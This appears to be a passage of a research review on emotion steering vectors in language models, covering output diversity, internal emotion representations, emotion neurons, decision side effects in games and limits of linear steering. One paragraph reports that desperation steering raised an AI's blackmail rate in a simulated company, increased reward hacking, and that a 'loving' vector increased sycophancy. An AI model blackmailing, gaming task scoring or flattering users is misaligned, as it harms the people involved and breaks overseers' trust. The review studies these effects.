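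An LLM judge scored the number and variety of research ideas from 0 to 10. STARS raised this score from 2.7 to 5.1 in a small Qwen model at temperature 0.2, but only from 5.4 to 5.8 at temperature 1, where ordinary sampling already provides much of the variety. Originality hardly changed at either temperature.

In principle, a program could add a joy vector to every answer and use STARS to keep the answers different from one another. But STARS doesn't distinguish differences in plot from differences in joy, so it might make some answers less joyful.

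### Evidence on emotion itself

None of the four steering studies in this section targeted an emotion. Cegin and colleagues came closest, with prompts that asked for positive or negative text, but they report diversity averaged over the sentiment and topic tasks. Their results can help design a test of emotion steering but can't replace one. The DExperts experiments measured how much the wording varied across 25 continuations of each prompt and found little change under sentiment control, but didn't measure whether the continuations had the same meaning.

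*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) measures variety in how models respond to questions about expressing emotions, without steering. It calculates an effective number of response categories:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of responses in category $i$. If the responses are spread evenly over four categories, the number is 4. If 90 percent fall in one category and 10 percent in another, it is about 1.4. Human responses had a higher effective number than the models' responses for every emotion and every cultural background tested. The models' ratings also correlated more strongly with one another (0.72) than with human ratings (0.47).

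However, this compares responses from many people with repeated samples from one model. One person answering the same question fifty times would probably be consistent too. The comparison shows that a single model is a poor substitute for a population, but it doesn't measure how varied the model's joyful or angry stories would be.

Part of this uniformity may predate chat training. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports that Olmo models already had homogeneous concepts of emotion after pre-training, and distinguishes this from the later narrowing of outputs.

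The generated tweets that Alsadhan studied are weaker evidence. Their emotional cues were consistent enough for a classifier to learn, but a classifier did equally well on human writing, so the scores don't show that the generated tweets were more uniform than the human writing.

*Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (2026) reports Dist-1 and Dist-2 for emotional text, but only for the best version of each prompting technique. These scores help in choosing between techniques, but showing how much emotion reduces diversity would require comparing emotional with neutral text at several intensities.

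Some researchers already try to prevent repetition when they generate emotional text. *Emo Pillars* (2025) describes building a large dataset for emotion classification from a wide variety of stories. A language model processes each story many times to infer the thoughts and emotions of different characters. It also writes several examples at once, with settings that make it less likely to reuse words. These methods vary the situation as well as the wording, so they address the risk that every angry text will be about the same thing, such as a late train.

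For EmoVec, Yong and colleagues generated five answers to each scenario at every steering strength, but only averaged their scores. Comparing these existing answers with one another, with and without steering, would show directly whether stronger emotion makes them more alike. With 80 test scenarios for each of eight emotions, the comparison could also show whether grief-like sadness reduces the variety of answers more than joy does.

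## Studies of how models represent emotion internally

A vector can change a text's emotion and nothing else only if the model represents emotion separately from the text's subject. Otherwise, a vector for anger might also introduce subjects associated with anger, such as late trains. The model's later layers must also use the emotion information only to choose a tone. If they also use it to choose an AI agent's next action, even a perfectly isolated anger vector will change the agent's decisions as well as its wording. Fluency and diversity scores wouldn't detect such a change, but researchers can look for it by studying the model's internals.

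### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

For their April 2026 paper on emotion concepts, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about people experiencing each of 171 emotions. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) describes the design. Every emotion had stories on the same 100 topics, 12 per topic, and the instructions banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms. The researchers computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the model's activations over that emotion's stories, from the 50th token on, and subtracting the average over the other emotions' stories. They then removed from the vectors the directions that explained half the variance in activations on a set of neutral dialogues.

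Using the same topics for every emotion cancels out the topic but not the events in the stories. On the topic of a delayed train, a grief story might be about a passenger who misses a funeral, and a joy story about a reunion on the platform. The grief vector could still partly represent funerals.

Barenholtz tested how much word associations alone could explain this kind of result. He used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. He represented each story as the average of its word vectors, which ignores word order and context. The original stories weren't available, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written under the same instructions. On new topics, the word vectors ranked a story with the target emotion above one without it 84 to 88 percent of the time. Stories about grief evidently share other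 vocabulary even when the word "grief" is banned.

A classifier's success therefore doesn't show that a model represents grief separately from the words and events that usually accompany it. Barenholtz's test doesn't cover what happens when researchers add the vectors to a model, which matters more for controlling emotion.

The vectors also overlap. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reports that the main direction in which they differ correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, with joy and contentment at one end and fear, sadness and anger at the other. Adding the anger vector should therefore also move the activations somewhat toward other unpleasant emotions. This may help explain why Diallo and colleagues' readers found text steered toward disgust as angry as text steered toward anger.

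Sofroniew and colleagues found that, in conversations, the model has one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. It uses the same directions for the assistant, the user and fictional characters. Someone who wants a furious character and a calm narrator may therefore need to add the anger vector only while the character is speaking.

The vectors' activity also varies from token to token, depending on which emotion is relevant at that point in the text. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so it doesn't reproduce this pattern.

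Steering with the vectors changed the model's behavior as well as its tone. In a simulated company where the model could blackmail someone, it did so 22 percent of the time without steering. According to Goldenberg and Gross, steering toward desperation raised this to 72 percent, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0. Williams adds that steering toward desperation also increased reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The "loving" vector increased sycophancy, much as fine-tuning for warmth made models more likely to agree with users' mistakes.

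Goldenberg and Gross doubt that such consistent vectors represent emotional states. They cite a meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies that found no consistent, specific pattern of brain regions for each emotion. They think a consistent fear vector looks more like the learned meaning of "fear" than an emotional state.

This objection matters less for controlling text than for whether models have emotions, because steering may need only a stable representation of the concept. But a stable vector can still have side effects. Goldenberg and Gross argue that the vectors influence output in the same way as any other feature of the context, which gives no reason to expect them to affect only tone.

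### Emotion depends on who is to blame

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) studied how ten models work out what someone is feeling. It used 6,800 descriptions of emotional events, whose writers had reported which of 13 emotions they felt. The writers had also rated 23 "appraisals", judgements about the event such as how pleasant it was and who caused it. The models had to name the emotion as the next word.

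The researchers first trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Accuracy stopped improving around the middle layers, by layer 10 of 16 in the smallest Llama model. They then copied activations from one description into the processing of another, five layers at a time, to see whether the model would name the first description's emotion. When they copied just the output of attention, the part of each layer that gathers information from earlier tokens, this worked only in a few middle layers.

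A task with similar syntax but no emotion depended mainly on the final layers instead. This is some evidence that models process emotion separately from grammar, and may help explain how moderate steering can change the emotion without producing ungrammatical sentences.

Emotion was much less separate from the meaning of the event. For each appraisal $a$, Tak and colleagues found the direction $v_a$ that best predicted its rating. They removed whatever that direction shared with the other appraisals, leaving $z_a$, and added the result to the activations:

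$$\tilde h = h + \beta\,\frac{z_a}{\lVert z_a\rVert}$$

At layer 9 of the smallest Llama model, strengthening the representation of an event as pleasant made the model output joy and pride more often, while weakening it made sadness, guilt and anger more frequent. Strengthening the representation of someone else as responsible for the event made anger more frequent, while weakening it made guilt more frequent. These effects generally grew with β.

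If this link also works in reverse, steering a story from guilt toward anger could change who is to blame, and therefore the plot. The experiment doesn't test this, because the model only had to name an emotion. Tak and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether appraisals cause the emotion inside the model, follow from it or just accompany it. Still, the link fits a result from Diallo and colleagues, who steered a description of family life toward anger and found that the family became poor.

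In the last layers, the directions for appraisals and emotions were almost at right angles, so the two had become separate. But changing the appraisals there had no effect on the emotion, presumably because earlier layers had already determined it. Changing them in the early layers didn't produce sensible results either.

### Emotion neurons

A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes a single number. If a small group of neurons handled anger and nothing else, a program could adjust them and leave the rest of the model alone. According to *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026), Lee and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that Llama models have neurons that respond selectively to particular emotions. The distribution of these neurons varies with the size of the model, so a researcher would probably have to find them again in each model.

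*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) tests whether neurons that respond to an emotion are needed to recognise it, by switching them off in models that process speech as well as text. Switching off the neurons for one emotion harmed recognition of that emotion much more than recognition of the others, which also worsened somewhat. Choosing the neurons that were most active for an emotion often failed to isolate those specific to it, and comparing neurons' activity across emotions worked better. These results concern recognising emotion in speech, so neurons for writing angry text may be more or less specialised.

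*Do LLMs "Feel"?* looks for the components that produce emotional expression in text. The researchers removed emotion words from all the inputs so that differences in activations between emotions couldn't come from the description of the situation. This control is useful, but it doesn't cover the events and details that a model adds in its answer.

### Changed decisions in games

*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (April 2026) measures side effects on decisions. The researchers steered 23 models, most with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, toward six emotions. The models made choices in situations based on seven standard games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game and a sealed-bid auction. The situations came from the board game Diplomacy, the video game StarCraft II and made-up workplace scenarios. The researchers also removed emotional wording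 from the options.

They calculated two effect sizes. If $y_0$ is the choice without steering, $y_e$ is the choice with it and $R$ is the range of possible choices, then

$$\text{total shift}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|y_e-y_0|}{R}\right],\qquad \text{expected shift}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\,(y_e-y_0)}{R}\right]$$

Here $d$ is 1 or −1 depending on which way the emotion tends to shift people's behavior, or 0 if research gives no clear direction. Suppose an agent can share between 0 and 10 coins, and steering it toward anger reduces its offer from 6 to 4. The total shift is 0.2, because the offer changes by 2 coins out of a possible 10. If angry people also tend to share less, the expected shift is also 0.2.

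The researchers repeated the test with random vectors. These are the averages over all the games for five of the models, answering without written reasoning:

| Model | Total shift, emotion | Total shift, random | Expected shift, emotion | Expected shift, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.346 | 0.349 | 0.039 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.227 | 0.238 | 0.074 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.373 | 0.369 | 0.039 | 0.002 |
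| Phi-4 mini | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.074 | −0.003 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

Emotion steering moved decisions by 15 to 37 percent of the possible range in these models, but random vectors moved them about as far. The two total shifts differed by no more than 0.011 in all 23 models. The paper calls this "pervasive decision vulnerability" to emotion steering, but disturbing the activations in any way seems to produce most of the shift.

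Only the expected shift looks specific to emotion, and it never averaged more than 0.074. It was much larger in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of some money and the other accepts or rejects it. It reached 0.33 for the responding player in one model. In the escalation game, where bidders keep raising their bids to avoid losing what they have already spent, the shift was close to zero and sometimes slightly negative.

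The vectors may also not have produced the intended emotions. To check this, the researchers steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and asked them to report their emotion. At a strength of 1, the target emotion was the most likely answer for 20 of 88 layers with anger and 3 with happiness, but for none with sadness, fear, disgust or surprise. Even at much higher strengths, steering toward fear worked at no more than 7 layers. The main experiment steered a third of the layers at once, which should have a stronger effect, but this check gives little reason to think that the results labelled "fear" reflect that emotion.

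In 18 of the 23 models, the total shift was larger when the model was asked to reason in writing before choosing. This may be because a bias in the first steps of the reasoning carries over into the later ones.

When steering an agent's tone also changes its decisions, that is a problem whether or not the emotion caused the change, but the fix depends on the cause. If any vector of that size disturbs the decisions, weaker steering might help, but a purer emotion vector won't help much.

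### When emotion becomes steerable

A model can learn to write angrily before anyone can steer it toward anger. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tested copies of the Crystal model from different points in its training. They gave each copy a little extra training on conversations, then built its emotion vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts. They multiplied each vector by 40, added it to the top ten layers, and had ChatGPT rate the emotion in the output.

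The anger vector had no notable effect until about 68 percent of the way through pre-training, after which its effect rose sharply. The model could express anger on request before then. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust took longer, and the results were still inconclusive at the end of training.

To explain the difference in timing, the researchers suggest that a model first learns about anger in a form that no single direction captures. Before 48 percent of pre-training, the anger vector barely matched the model's activations for new test prompts. After 68 percent, it matched them well in the higher layers. Some of the difference might also come from using the same multiplier throughout, because adding a vector of a given length has less effect on longer activation vectors.

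Success with one emotion is therefore weak evidence about another, even a closely related one. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about other behaviours. Steering worked better where the activations for positive and negative examples were further apart, and was unreliable where the target behaviour had no coherent direction. Prompting doesn't need such a direction, so it may be the better choice for emotions such as disgust in models like Crystal.

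### Control strength and emotional intensity

Steering vectors rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its activations. Two further claims often accompany it. "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector in the same direction represents more of the concept, so adding more of the joy vector should make the text more joyful. "Composition as addition" means that the sum of two vectors represents both concepts, so adding the joy and fear vectors should produce text that expresses both joy and fear.

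*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample to each claim. In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, at four different strengths. In the second, he trained two vectors that steered toward separate tasks, but their sum steered toward an unrelated third task.

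A small example shows how this is possible. Neural networks often contain functions that ignore an input until it passes a threshold. Let $r(x)$ be $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and suppose a later layer computes

$$f(x)=r(x-1)-2\,r(x-2)+r(x-3)$$

where $x$ is how far the activations have moved in the steering direction. At strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the result is 0, 1, 0 and 0, so this part of the network responds at a strength of 2 and ignores the others. Other parts with different thresholds could respond at 3 or 4. A similar function, $r(x+y-1)$, stays at 0 when either of two vectors has a strength of 1 on its own, but gives 1 when both are present.

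Control strength is therefore not a measure of emotional intensity. A joy vector that makes text mildly joyful at a strength of 1 may not make it more joyful at 2, so researchers have to check each strength they plan to use. They also have to check mixed emotions. Tak and colleagues report conflicting results from combining appraisals to make events seem both more pleasant and more someone else's doing. In the text, they report that the model named pride and no longer joy, but in a figure caption, they report that joy increased. Joy is the more plausible result, because people usually feel proud of things they did themselves.

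One could object to the counterexamples because Hewitt trained his vectors to behave this way, while researchers build most emotion vectors by averaging activations over emotional text. Hewitt replies that an average of activations is no more natural than a trained vector, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving quality. He also accepts that some directions may be linear. His experiments prove that exceptions to the rule exist, but they don't show how often ordinary emotion vectors are among them.

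The emotion experiments suggest that the effects of such vectors are fairly predictable over a limited range of strengths. With EmoVec, average emotion scores rose steadily as strength increased. In Diallo and colleagues' study, readers' ratings of disgust also rose steadily, but their ratings of anger, joy and sadness dropped at the highest setting. None of these vectors ended up controlling an unrelated task, as Hewitt's did.

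Emotion rose steadily with control strength, but not in proportion to it. Doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 roughly tripled the increase in disgust over unsteered text, from 1.23 points to 3.85. The same strength also produced different amounts of each emotion. Within a tested range, control strength can therefore be used to rank texts roughly by intensity, but not to predict how intense a text will be.

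A vector that produces the right emotion may also not match the model's own representation of it. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into the directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in a small Gemma model. The direction for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4 percent of the time. The autoencoder's directions may be poor matches for the concepts, so this result doesn't prove that the vectors lack those concepts. Still, a vector labeled "anger" may have effects other than the one researchers looked for.
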